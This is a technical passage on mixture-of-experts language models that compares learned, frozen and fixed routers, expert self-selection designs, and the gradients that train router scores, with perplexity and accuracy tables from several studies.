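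Training does shape the router, but some of what it learns concerns the sorting itself. Suppose that each token's hidden state is the sum of a part common to all tokens and a part specific to that token. The common part pushes every token towards the same experts. Wang and colleagues prove in their second proposition that, when router scores are small, a load-balancing loss pushes the router to give the common part the same score for every expert, so that it no longer affects how the experts are ranked. They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with such a loss, but not in Trinity-Mini-Base, whose developers balanced the loads in another way.

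All this is good evidence against the idea that a router matches topics to specialists, but weaker evidence against arbitration. Any given expert would produce nearly identical results for two tokens with nearly identical hidden states, so even a perfect arbiter would usually send both to the same expert. A linear router can also encode which experts do better on which inputs, as the gate in Jacobs and Jordan's "what" and "where" experiment did. The proposition explains why similar tokens stay together, but not why a group goes to expert 7 instead of expert 12. To find out whether that pairing has to be learned, researchers have to test routing that isn't learned.

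### Training with the learned choice removed

Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021), in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*, replaced the router with a lookup table, fixed before training, that assigned every token in the vocabulary to one expert. They made the assignments either at random or to balance the load across experts. They compared this model with the Switch Transformer, which uses a learned router to send each token to one expert. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 23 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 23 equally likely tokens.

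With 64 experts in a single layer, the table outperformed the learned router (23.16 compared to 23.65). Its advantage was larger with 128 experts, and in a separate comparison at 4.5 billion parameters it also outperformed BASE Layers, another learned method. The learned router did better when five layers had 16 experts each, provided that Roller and colleagues used its best load-balancing setting. It also did better on a dataset with a vocabulary of about 268,000 tokens.

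The results depended heavily on what the table used to assign experts. Assigning them by the token's position in the text gave 25.07, no better than the 24.90 of a dense network without experts. Assigning them by the previous token gave 24.16. So the sorting has to depend on something relevant, but similarity may be the wrong choice. Putting similar tokens with the same expert gave 23.90, worse than the 23.22 of a random table. Roller and colleagues suggest that the fine distinctions are between similar tokens, which therefore benefit from separate experts. Linear routers tend to send similar tokens to the same expert.

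A lookup table ignores context completely. *Towards an Empirical Understanding of MoE Design Choices* (Fan, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) instead used an ordinary router, which scores hidden states, and varied how it was trained. The models were the size of GPT-2 small, with four experts per layer, two of which ran. One version trained the router in the usual way, another froze it at its random starting values, and a third gave it new random values at every training step. Each version had two forms, one that routed every token separately and one that sent a whole stretch of text to the same two experts in a layer.

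The frozen router matched the learned one in both forms, and only the constantly changing router did badly. Its perplexity was close to that of a dense network with one feed-forward network per layer (11.82), which suggests the other experts added almost nothing. Fan and colleagues also tried an intuitive rule that assigned one expert to each of the four languages in the data. It did slightly worse than a learned router that also made one choice for all layers.

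In *Self-Routing* (2026), Mohamud, Wagner and Ravanelli repeated the comparison with eight experts per layer. One version had no router matrix and used the last eight entries of the hidden state directly as the router scores. It reached a perplexity of 27.4, against 26.7 for a learned router, and did at least as well as the learned router on four other tests. When they used eight randomly chosen entries instead, perplexity fell to 26.5.

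*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) tested the design of the router more broadly. (Equifinality means reaching the same end by different paths.) The paper compared five routers that score experts by the angle between a token's vector and the expert's, in models with 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Some routed a token once per layer, and others routed it several times, recalculating its position in between. Over 15 runs, the five designs scored between 33.93 and 34.72. An ordinary learned matrix did better, at 32.76, but it had over five times as many routing parameters. An angle-based router with a similar number of routing parameters scored 33.14.

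The table below gives perplexities for the main comparisons. They are comparable only within a row.

| Experiment | Learned router | Frozen router | Fixed table by token | Re-randomized router | Dense network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roller and colleagues, one layer of 64 experts | 23.65 | – | 23.16 | – | 24.90 |
| Roller and colleagues, five layers of 16 | 23.00 | – | 23.21 | – | 24.90 |
| Fan and colleagues, whole text routed together | 10.67 | 10.60 | – | 11.69 | 10.83 |
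| Fan and colleagues, tokens routed separately | 9.91 | 9.81 | – | 11.75 | 10.83 |
| Mohamud and colleagues | 26.7 | 27.0 | – | 34.6 | 33.6 |
| Ternovtsii and Bilak | 32.76 | 35.03 | – | – | 34.49 |

The dense networks do about as much computation per token as the mixture-of-experts models they are compared with, except in Mohamud and colleagues' study, where the dense network does about half as much feed-forward computation.

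The last row is the weakest evidence for the sorting view, despite the paper's title. A dense network with the same computation scored 34.49, in the middle of the range for the five designs. If a thousand experts per layer improve so little on having none, the choice among them can hardly matter, and the result may not carry over to models whose experts help a lot. In the experiments by Fan and by Mohamud, however, the experts clearly helped, and models with frozen routers got all or nearly all of the benefit. But the models were small, and Fan and colleagues could run each only once.

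Sorting tasks more cleanly among experts doesn't seem to improve accuracy much either. *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) reports that ordinary training spread each task over many experts. Adding a loss term that rewarded sending each task to its own expert matched tasks clearly to experts, but accuracy stayed about the same, with a slight gain when there were more experts.

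### Why a frozen router can do well

Freezing a router that computes $s = Wh$ fixes only $W$. The hidden state $h$ comes from earlier layers, which keep learning. Suppose two uses of the word "bank" both produce the hidden state $(1, 2)$, for which the example router selects experts 1 and 2, and the model would predict better if a different pair of experts handled the financial use. Training can change the earlier layers so that the financial use produces $(2, 1)$ instead. The scores are then 1, 2, 3 and 1, so experts 3 and 2 run. The gate weights provide the training signal for this change because they depend on $h$ as well as $W$.

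There is usually plenty of room for such adjustments. Suppose that $W'$ is the matrix that training would have found if it had been free to. The frozen matrix gives exactly the same scores if the earlier layers add a correction $\delta$ to the hidden state such that

$$W\delta = (W' - W)h, \quad \text{because then} \quad W(h + \delta) = W'h.$$

A suitable $\delta$ exists whenever the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, which is practically certain for random rows as long as there are no more experts than entries in the hidden state. In Mohamud and colleagues' main experiment, the hidden state has 768 entries and the router has eight rows, so the scores depend on eight directions and the other 760 remain free for everything else the model has to represent. The version without a router matrix shows this adaptation directly. After training, the eight entries used as scores separated the tokens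 into regions by expert much more clearly than randomly chosen other entries did.

The experts adapt too. They all start as untrained networks of the same shape, so it doesn't matter which one receives a given group of tokens, as long as the same one keeps receiving it. Constant re-randomization does so badly because it destroys this consistency.

Frozen routers and lookup tables therefore support different conclusions. In a model with a frozen router, training still affects which tokens go to which expert, because it changes the earlier layers. Those layers may well match tokens to experts, so the result is evidence against arbitration by the router matrix but not against arbitration by the network as a whole. With a lookup table, nothing the model learns can change which expert a token gets, yet the experts still specialize enough for the model to compete with models that learn their routing.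 This is the best evidence that experts can specialize without any judgement about them.

It does require experts that can still learn. *KALAVAI* (2026) combined language models that had been trained separately on different domains, so each was already a specialist when routing began. Giving them all equal weight was 1.19% worse than using the best single specialist, while a trained linear router was 7.70% better. But even here the gain came from assigning inputs correctly, because a hand-written rule that sent each domain to its own specialist matched the trained router's loss to within a few millionths.

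### Changing the choice after training

A trained model can depend on its routing rule even if a fixed rule works as well in training as a learned one. In a model that routes tokens with a random lookup table, another random table would have done as well at the start. But by the end of training, each expert has adapted to the tokens it receives, and shuffling the table would send tokens to experts that have never handled them. The success of frozen routers therefore doesn't show that routing decisions hardly matter, though people often take it that way.

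Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, tested this dependence in an image model, whose tokens are small patches of a picture. They took a trained model and replaced one router at a time with a random one. This did little harm in most of the middle layers, but accuracy depended heavily on the routers in the last two expert layers. When they replaced the routers cumulatively, starting from the first expert layer and moving up, performance fell quickly. Later layers seem able to compensate for one random router in the middle of the network, but not for a series of them.

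Current language models depend on their routers even more clearly. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, changed the routing rule of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. They always ran eight experts, so the amount of computation stayed the same:

| Rule applied to the finished model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Perplexity on code |
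|---|---|---|
| The model's own routing | 6.64 | 2.59 |
| Same experts, equal gate weights | 9.95 | 3.11 |
| Experts drawn at random in proportion to the router's probabilities | 27.22 | 6.09 |
| Experts drawn uniformly at random | 117.39 | 18.69 |

Which experts run matters far more than how the layer weights them. The last row measures only how badly the model performs when experts receive unfamiliar tokens and pass strange hidden states on to the next layer, not how good the router's choices are.

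One of Ternovtsii and Bilak's designs routes each token three times per layer. By the end of training, the three selections were 97% the same, and designs that route only once did slightly better, so the repeated routing seems unnecessary. But the trained model had come to rely on it, since forcing the model to reuse its first selection raised perplexity from 34.62 to 37.26.

### When the router sends images to the wrong experts

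Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Thinking*, describe a case in which a trained model's own choices seem to cause mistakes. They gave Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that accepts both text and images, 500 mathematics problems as text and then as pictures of the same text. It solved 92.8% of the text versions and between 87.4% and 89.0% of the pictures, depending on their visual complexity. In about 70% of the problems it solved only as text, the model read the picture correctly but then made a reasoning error.

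Xu and colleagues looked for experts that the router selected much more often for mathematics than for general text, and found them mostly in the middle layers. The more complex pictures also changed the routing most in those layers, and the model was least accurate on the versions that changed it most. They call this routing distraction, meaning that image inputs lead the router away from the experts that the reasoning needs.

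To test the idea, they raised the router scores of the relevant experts by a moderate amount while the model was running, without any retraining. They identified these experts from just 20 examples. As controls, they gave the same boost to randomly chosen experts, and also tried forcing the relevant experts to the top of the ranking. The averages over six sets of visual reasoning problems, in per cent correct, were as follows:

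| Model | Unchanged | Relevant experts boosted | Random experts boosted | Relevant experts forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-16B-A3B | 28.65 | 31.01 | 27.84 | 29.38 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 59.24 | 60.72 | 56.25 | 56.42 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 47.93 | 49.10 | 47.14 | 44.68 |

The largest gain on any one set was 3.17 percentage points, for Kimi-VL. For Qwen3-VL on the pictured mathematics problems, the boost recovered 1.22 points, about a quarter of the gap between pictures and text. So misrouting is probably part of the problem, but most of the gap remains. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't strictly established causation. They also had to choose the layers and the strength of the boost separately for each model, which may slightly inflate the results.

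The finding fits the sorting view well and is hard to explain on the arbiter view. A problem requires the same reasoning whether it is presented as text or as a picture, so an arbiter that compared the experts' merits would choose much the same experts for both. A router that reacts to hidden states will choose differently whenever the picture changes those states. But the finding also counts against any version of the sorting view in which the choice of experts doesn't matter, because a modest change to the ranking changed the model's accuracy.

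### How much better routing could add

Several recent studies have looked for better routes through unchanged language models. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled alternative sets of experts for the same token, with equal computation, in four models. They scored each set by the probability it gave to the next token in a correct piece of reasoning. When the model was confident about a token, the router's choices aligned well with this score. On the uncertain tokens that hard reasoning depends on, the router gave no useful guidance, although better sets of experts consistently existed. *C3PO* (2025) likewise reports a substantial accuracy gap between a model's usual selections and the best ones available on six benchmarks.

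Changing only the gate weights helps much less. *Beyond Routing* (2026) kept the experts that OLMoE-1B-7B had selected and looked for better weights in four of the model's layers. The best available weights lowered the loss by about 0.02, and most of that came from giving one selected expert all the weight. This agrees with Chen and Yao's finding that selection matters more than weighting.

Some of the poor selections probably occur because a linear router scores each expert separately. An expert's score, $w_i \cdot h$, does not depend on which other experts will run. *MoE-Spec* (2026) found that routers therefore tend to pick several experts from the same cluster, whose contributions overlap. A procedure that added experts one at a time, choosing each to cover what the earlier ones had not, avoided this redundancy.

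These gaps are upper limits, because the search for the best route uses information that the model doesn't have when it runs. In an extreme example, Roller and colleagues assigned experts by the token that was about to come next, and perplexity dropped from 23.16 to 1.97. No real router could do this, because the choice of expert reveals much of the answer. With 64 experts and a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, it narrows the next token to roughly 125 possibilities. When they used a model's prediction of the next token instead, the benefit vanished and perplexity was 25.02. Sampling many routes and keeping whichever one favoured the right answer also benefits from hindsight, though less drastically. Xu and colleagues obtained more modest gains of one to three points, but their method didn't need the answers to the test problems, so their results are a better guide to what improved routing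 could add in practice.

### Experiments that would settle the two questions

To find out whether a learned rule beats a fixed one, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with a learned router, a frozen router and a lookup table. Each model would need billions of parameters and hundreds of experts in every layer. Researchers would also have to train each kind several times and tune a balancing method separately for the learned version. They should include a dense network that uses the same amount of computation, to confirm that the experts help. The small experiments so far suggest that learning the router brings little, but Roller and colleagues' results reversed when they went from one expert layer to five, and current models have dozens.

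It is easier to test whether a trained model depends on its routing rule, because the test needs only a finished model and a different rule. Chen and Yao's results show that one current model does. It is still unclear whether this dependence reflects the experts' merits or only the model's adaptation to the rule over a long training run. One way to find out would be to keep the experts and all other layers of a finished model fixed, reset the routers to random values, and train only the routers on the usual loss. Neither the experts nor the layers that produce the hidden states could then adapt to an arbitrary rule, so the routers would have to learn which experts suit which tokens. If the routers returned to their old choices, the training signal must contain information about the experts' merits. If they settled on different choices with the same perplexity, then several ways of sorting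 tokens serve the same experts equally well.

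## The view that the experts should choose themselves

If a router cannot evaluate the experts, one option is to remove it. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Autonomy-of-Experts Models*. They argue that a router predicts without labels, because the training data don't record which expert should handle a token. The router has to learn by trial and error, which wastes training steps. Its mistakes can also do lasting harm, because when a token reaches an unsuitable expert, gradient descent changes that expert to handle it, which can interfere with what the expert already did well.

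Their alternative is to select experts by a signal from inside the experts. It draws on a reading of feed-forward networks as a kind of memory, in which the first half compares the input with stored patterns and the second half retrieves whatever goes with the patterns that match. On that reading, an expert with relevant knowledge should respond strongly in its first half. Lv and colleagues describe this as experts "knowing" what they know. In practice, they choose experts for each token by the overall magnitude of the numbers computed inside each expert.

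Letting experts choose themselves fixes one weakness of the ordinary router. If an engineer swapped the weights of two experts, the router would keep sending tokens to the old slots, whereas each expert's bid for a token would move with its weights.

### Bidding with a partial calculation

Running every expert in full would throw away the savings that make mixture-of-experts models attractive. In Autonomy-of-Experts, each expert therefore computes only a short first step. It multiplies the hidden state by a small matrix of its own, $D_i$, and its score is the size of the result (the square root of the sum of the squared entries):

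$$c_i = D_i h, \qquad s_i = \|c_i\|.$$

The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into gate weights with a softmax, as before. The losers stop. The winners carry on from the response they have already computed:

$$E_i(h) = O_i\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(U_i c_i) \odot P_i h\big).$$

Here $U_i$ expands the short response, $P_i$ separately transforms the hidden state, and $O_i$ produces the output. SiLU is a smooth function that mostly suppresses negative numbers, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry.

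Suppose four experts respond to a token with $(1, 2)$, $(3, 1)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(-1, 1)$. These responses have sizes of 2.24, 3.16, 2 and 1.41. With $k = 2$, experts 1 and 2 continue, with gate weights of 0.28 and 0.72. In the best of the small models that Lv and colleagues trained, the hidden state had 768 entries, each response had 256, and the expanded middle of an expert had 3,840.

### Taking the routers out of finished models

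Before training anything, Lv and colleagues removed the routers from two existing models, Mixtral 8×7B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. Every expert ran up to a chosen point, and only those with the largest responses there completed their computation. These experts were not designed to be selected this way, so they have a single matrix $G_i$ in place of $U_i D_i$. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

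| How the model selected experts | Mixtral, MMLU | Phi, MMLU | Mixtral, ARC | Phi, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own router | 70.4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 67.4 |
| Size of $G_i h$ | 64.2 | 29.4 | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| Size of $P_i h$ | 62.1 | 34.6 | 53.4 | 40.4 |
| Size of $\mathrm{SiLU}(G_i h)$ | 61.7 | 38.0 | 58.8 | 47.5 |
| Size of the two readings multiplied | 66.6 | 27.9 | 58.8 | 35.3 |
| Size of the final output | 66.7 | 29.7 | 58.6 | 36.4 |

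Mixtral kept up to 95% of its MMLU score without any retraining, but Phi kept less than half. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so even with the best signal, Phi lost roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Lv and colleagues summarize Phi as preserving 71% of its performance, but that figure comes from ARC.

The experiment didn't include a version that selected experts at random, so it is hard to tell how much of Mixtral's score came from the bids. The bids probably contributed some of it, because Mixtral scored only 39.8 to 57.8 on MMLU with two other ways of measuring size.

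The link between the size of an expert's response and its selection varies in other models too. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, compared the experts that a model's router selected with those it did not. The selected experts' responses, measured at $G_i h$, were larger by 0.47 standard deviations in OLMoE, 0.17 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.01 in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But agreement with the router is an imperfect test of whether response size is a good basis for selection, because the router may select the wrong experts.

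Lv and colleagues conclude from their test only that ordinary training does not reward a model for indicating an expert's suitability through the size of any particular response. They therefore trained new models that selected experts by response size from the start.

### Training with bids from the start

The main comparison used models with 732 million parameters, of which 247 million were active, trained on 100 billion tokens. Each layer had eight experts and ran two. The table gives average accuracy on eight tests, with and without a load-balancing loss.

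| Design | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router | 43.28 | 43.68 |
| Enlarged router | – | 43.71 |
| Bids from 64 numbers | 43.81 | 44.12 |
| Bids from 128 numbers | 44.39 | 44.04 |
| Bids from 256 numbers | 44.12 | 44.46 |
| Bids from 512 numbers | 43.77 | 44.08 |

Every bidding version did better than every router version. The enlarged router had as many parameters as the bidding matrices, so using more parameters for choosing experts can't alone explain the gain.

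The gain is small, though, from 43.68 with the usual design to 44.46 with the best bidding version, and most of the tests were too hard for models of this size. Nearly three quarters of the gain comes from two tests, SST-2 (judging whether a film review is positive) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). These models scored between 51% and 55% on both, and guessing would score about 50%. The training loss is better evidence, and it was lower with bidding than with a router, except when the bids used only 64 numbers.

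Lv and colleagues report a larger advantage for bidding at 4 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, which tests picking the most sensible continuation of a passage, bidding scored 36.8 and the router 35.8.

Computation is the bigger obstacle. With eight experts per layer, the best small version trained at 93% of the ordinary model's speed. But every expert has to compute a bid for every token, so the wasted work grows with the number of experts that aren't selected. A later study with the same first author, *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2025), tried bidding with 64 experts per layer in a model of 3 billion parameters. It still gave better results than an ordinary router, but took 1.6 times the training hours and 1.3 times the memory. With 256 experts and 15 billion parameters, bidding required too much compute to train. The study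 instead kept the router and added a loss term to align it with the experts.

In a toy experiment, Lv, Xie and colleagues trained tiny classifiers with two experts to tell two kinds of input apart, and the two designs divided the work differently. The router sent each kind to a different expert, so it was in effect doing the classification. With bidding, one expert learned to handle both kinds and the other stayed idle. When a third kind of input appeared, the router split it between both experts. In the bidding model, the trained expert responded to it even more weakly than the idle one, so the idle expert took it over and the model ended up with a sensible division of labour.

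### Thresholds instead of a ranking

Autonomy-of-Experts still has a central step, because the layer ranks the bids and divides a fixed total of gate weight among the winners. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts*, remove that step as well. Each expert learns its own threshold $b_i$, and its gate weight is the amount by which its response exceeds that threshold:

$$G_i = \max(0, \; \|D_i h\| - b_i).$$

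The expert runs if $G_i$ is at least $\theta$, which the designers set for the whole model. With the four responses from the example and thresholds of 1, 2.5, 0.5 and 1, the gate weights are 1.24, 0.66, 1.5 and 0.41. If $\theta = 1$, experts 1 and 3 run, although expert 2 had the largest response. On another token, all four experts or none of them might run.

The design has no router, top-k or softmax, but it has a load-balancing term. Nearly all experts are active at the start of training, and the training procedure automatically strengthens the term until only the intended share runs. The term also pushes towards equal use of experts and similar numbers of experts per token. Training therefore still applies some central pressure, even though each expert's activation depends only on its own response and threshold when the model is in use.

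Liu and colleagues compared four designs at about 95 million parameters and nearly equal computation. One of them, ReMoE, keeps the router but replaces top-k and softmax with a cutoff at zero.

| Design | Router | Top-k and softmax | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mixture of experts | yes | yes | 31.22 |
| Autonomy-of-Experts | no | yes | 30.31 |
| ReMoE | yes | no | 29.60 |
| Routing-Free | no | no | 28.33 |

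Removing the router helped, but removing top-k and softmax helped more. The routing-free model did well only when its layers could run different numbers of experts. When Liu and colleagues required every layer to run the same share of experts, perplexity rose from 28.74 to 39.44, much worse than the ordinary model, which also runs the same number of experts in every layer. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from letting the amount of computation vary, rather than from self-selection itself.

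At the largest size, about 0.8 billion parameters, perplexity was 19.97, compared with 24.58 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model was hardly better than one about a third of its size (25.00), so it may have been a weak baseline. Accuracy on nine tests improved by an average of 0.77 points over three model sizes ($p = 0.037$, one-sided). About four fifths of that gain came from SST-2, on which the ordinary models scored 49%.

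These tests may also be insensitive to the choice of experts. Liu and colleagues varied $\theta$ in a trained model so that from 4% to 100% of the experts ran, and average accuracy stayed between 39.1 and 40.8. They interpret this as robustness, but it could equally mean that a model this small guesses most of the answers, whichever experts it uses.

### Experts that pick their tokens

Expert-choice routing, introduced in 2022, reverses the direction of the selection. Usually each token gets its highest-scoring experts. Here each expert takes its highest-scoring tokens from a batch, up to a fixed number. Suppose that two experts may take two tokens each:

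| Token | Score for expert 1 | Score for expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Both experts take A and B. C and D get no expert, and their hidden states pass through the layer unchanged. The load is equal without a balancing term, but Do, Le and Tran (2025) warn in *Sparse Mixture of Experts as Unified Competitive Learning* that the method risks discarding important tokens. Whether a token gets an expert also depends on the other tokens in the batch, which is awkward when a model generates one token at a time.

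In the usual version of expert choice, an ordinary router still produces the scores, but it ranks tokens for each expert instead of experts for each token. The method can also use the size of each expert's own response as the score. When Lv and colleagues tried this, average accuracy was 44.17, compared with 43.89 using router scores.

### Open competition as a lesson for the router

Bidding can also be used to train a router. In *CompeteSMoE* (Pham, Do and colleagues, 2024), a competition runs all the experts in full and selects the ones with the largest final outputs. This takes too much compute to do at every step, so each layer holds a competition only occasionally, for example on 5% of training steps. On those steps, an extra loss term trains the router to predict the result by penalizing the squared difference between its gate weights and the ones the competition produced. On the other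 steps, the router selects the experts as usual.

This answers the complaint about missing labels, since the router now has a target, the size of the experts' outputs. But the theory behind the method doesn't show that this is the right target. Pham and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated experts shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ training examples, but their proof assumes that the data came from a model that itself selects experts by the size of their responses. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) published an improved version of the method under the same name, with a proof that competition needs fewer training examples than softmax routing.

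### Why a large response may not mean a good answer

In Autonomy-of-Experts, an engineer can raise an expert's bid without changing its output. The output depends on $D_i$ only through the product $U_i D_i$, so doubling $D_i$ and halving $U_i$ doubles the bid but leaves the output on every token the same. In the example, this would raise expert 3's bid from 2 to 4, and it would win the token with about 70% of the gate weight even though its output had not improved.

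Lv and colleagues considered this danger, which they call the "ego" expert. They tracked the average size of each expert's response during training and found that experts in the same layer ended up at similar levels. A few started out much weaker but caught up without intervention, and they caught up sooner when a load-balancing term was added. So no expert in these models came to dominate by always producing the largest response. Similar averages rule out a constant bias, but they don't show that an expert responds more strongly to the tokens it handles well.

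Training does push the bids in that direction, but with the same kind of signal that an ordinary router gets, which gives no feedback about the experts that weren't selected. The bids are therefore predictions without labels too. Squaring a bid makes the resemblance clearer:

$$s_i^2 = h^\top D_i^\top D_i \, h.$$

Autonomy-of-Experts computes a score from the hidden state, as a router does, but it uses a more elaborate formula and parameters that the expert also uses for its own work. Researchers could test which difference matters by giving a router the same formula but matrices that the experts don't use. If that router did as well as Autonomy-of-Experts, the gain would come from the formula and not from any self-assessment.

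The bid also comes before most of the expert has run. Like a router score, it would stay the same for a given hidden state if someone corrupted the expert's output matrix $O_i$. Ranking the final outputs, as in CompeteSMoE, would pick up such damage but might reward it, because a fault that made the outputs larger would win the expert more tokens. (How far one expert with extreme outputs can sway the whole model is a separate question.)

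### Comparing bids with actual errors

An older design directly penalizes an expert for bidding high and then doing badly, which none of these recent designs does. *A neural model for multi-expert architectures* (Toussaint, 2002) describes networks in which each expert has an extra output that switches its other outputs on or off and competes with the corresponding outputs of the other experts. Under one of its training rules, the winning expert's bid moves towards 1 minus that expert's error, so over time the bid becomes a forecast of the expert's performance. For example, if an expert wins with a bid of 0.9 and its error is 0.4, training lowers the bid towards 0.6.

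The rule corrects only the winner, so an expert that bids too low could stay idle. To limit this, Toussaint's procedure picks a winner at random 10% of the time. He tested a simple version with two competing units on a task that required either copying or inverting eight binary digits. The network learned to use different units for the two subtasks. With large initial weights, however, one unit sometimes won from the start and the other never learned anything.

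Bidding without such a check ranks the experts, but it counts as arbitration only if the bids reflect merit. Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts is further from arbitration because it never compares the experts with each other. Even if every bid were accurate, two experts that would contribute the same thing could both run.

Researchers could test the bids in a trained model by forcing each expert in a layer to run in turn on the same token, with the same gate weight, and recording the loss on the next token. If bids are informative, higher bids should tend to go with lower losses. Running the same test on the router scores of a matching ordinary model would show whether bids are more informative than those scores. The experts' outputs would need rescaling to a common size, since otherwise an output could change the prediction a lot just because it was large.

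Even a positive result would be ambiguous, because training on the tokens it was selected for should be enough to make each expert better at them. Experts assigned tokens by a random lookup table could pass the same test. A cleaner test would use experts that had their skills before selection began, such as the separately trained specialists in *KALAVAI*. If the right specialist usually gave the largest response without any further training, response size would be evidence of skill.

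## Whether router scores reflect what the experts can do

An ordinary router computes its scores using a matrix separate from the experts, so any information the scores contain about the experts' abilities must come from training. The training signal, which can be derived exactly with the chain rule, is a comparison between experts, though a narrower one than the 1991 gate was trained on.

### The gradient on a router score

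Write $o = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} g_i E_i(h)$ for the combined output of the selected experts, and $\nabla_o L$ for the list of numbers that gives how fast the loss would rise with each entry of $o$. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the gradient for a layer whose gate weights add up to 1 over the selected experts. Raising $s_i$ gives expert $i$ a larger share at the others' expense, which moves the combined output towards expert $i$'s own:

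$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_i} = g_i\big(E_i(h) - o\big), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_i} = g_i \, \nabla_o L \cdot \big(E_i(h) - o\big).$$

Gradient descent moves the score against its gradient, so the score rises when moving the combined output slightly towards expert $i$'s output would lower the loss. In that sense, the expert did better than the combined output.

In the earlier example, experts 1 and 2 run with scores of 2 and 1. Suppose that the loss gradient is $(1, -1)$, so the prediction would improve if the first entry were lower and the second higher. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores:

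| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weight before | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Output | (0.5, 0) | (-1, 1) |
| Output minus combined output | (0.40, -0.27) | (-1.10, 0.73) |
| Inner product with the loss gradient | 0.67 | -1.83 |
| Gradient on the score | 0.49 | -0.49 |
| Score after | 1.51 | 1.49 |
| Gate weight after | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This does compare two candidates on the current token, as the arbiter view requires. But it rewards an expert for moving the blend in a useful direction, which even a bad answer can do. Suppose the desired output is 1, and two experts with gate weights of 0.9 and 0.1 output 1.5 and -3. The blend is 1.05, slightly too high, so the gradient raises the score of the expert that is off by 4 and lowers the score of the one that is off by 0.5. The 1991 responsibilities would have moved both scores the other way.

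According to a theorem in *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026), the gradient raises an expert's router score as soon as that expert has even a slight advantage in loss on a token. This seems to rule out a mismatch between router scores and what the experts can do, but the theorem assumes each expert has its own loss, and experts don't have one when the layer adds their outputs together.

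Standard training treats the selection of experts as a constant and sends the gradient only through the gate weights, which *GRIN* (2024) describes as using the gating gradient as a proxy for the router's. This trains the scores to weight the experts that ran, but the layer also uses them to choose which experts run. Chen and Yao's experiments showed that this choice matters far more than the weighting.

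### Experts that did not run

The gradient on an unselected expert's score is exactly zero. Yoon and colleagues call this the counterfactual blind spot. Two sets of eight experts would generally give different losses on the same token, but training computes only the loss for the selected set.

The gradients on the selected experts' scores always add up to zero, as 0.49 and -0.49 do in the example, which makes the blind spot worse. If experts 1 and 2 both handle a token badly, the token's signal cannot lower both of their scores. It can bring expert 3 into the selection only by raising one of those scores and lowering the other below expert 3's, which happens without any evidence that expert 3 would handle the token better.

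The picture changes a little when the softmax runs over all the experts and the layer doesn't rescale the survivors. The selected experts' scores get the same kind of gradient as before. An unselected expert $j$ now gets

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j} = -g_j \, \nabla_o L \cdot o,$$

where $g_j$ is the small weight that the softmax gave it before the cut. With the numbers above, the scores of experts 3 and 4 fall by about 0.013 and 0.005. They fall because the combined output was helping, and any weight on an outsider shrinks that output. Had it been doing harm, both scores would have risen. So the router can learn that the selected experts should contribute less on such tokens, but it gets no hint of which other expert would do better, since $E_j$ does not appear in the formula. *VER* (2025), on robot vision, likewise concludes that inactive experts receive only weak updates that don't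 depend on their outputs, so a useful one may never get back in.

Load balancing doesn't compare what different experts would do with a token either. Yoon and colleagues show that the gradient of a standard balancing loss depends on the experts' loads and the router's probabilities, not on what any expert would have output. Balancing can make neglected experts run more often, which gives them chances to prove useful, but it does so without regard to the loss on each token.

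### Ways of filling the gap

The simplest remedy is to add random noise to the scores during training, so that experts just below the cutoff sometimes run. *Towards Understanding Mixture of Experts in Deep Learning* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a widely used way to encourage exploration. *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing* (2023) describes a related method, borrowed from reinforcement learning, in which the router draws an expert at random according to its probabilities and the negative of the loss serves as the reward. Both methods provide evidence about other choices over many tokens, but each token still yields only one outcome.

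Other methods change the gradient instead. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a model with about a trillion parameters, keeps the usual top-k selection in the forward pass but lets the gradient flow back through a softmax over all the experts, a technique called a straight-through estimator. Every score then gets a signal on every token, but the unselected experts still produce no output, so the signal for their scores should have the uninformative form derived above.

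DenseMixer closes the gap fully. *ProbMoE* (2026) describes its gradient on each score as including the term $\nabla_o L \cdot E_j(h)$ for every expert $j$, selected or not. This requires running all the experts during training, which gives up much of the computational saving that makes mixture-of-experts models attractive. The finished model still runs only the selected experts.

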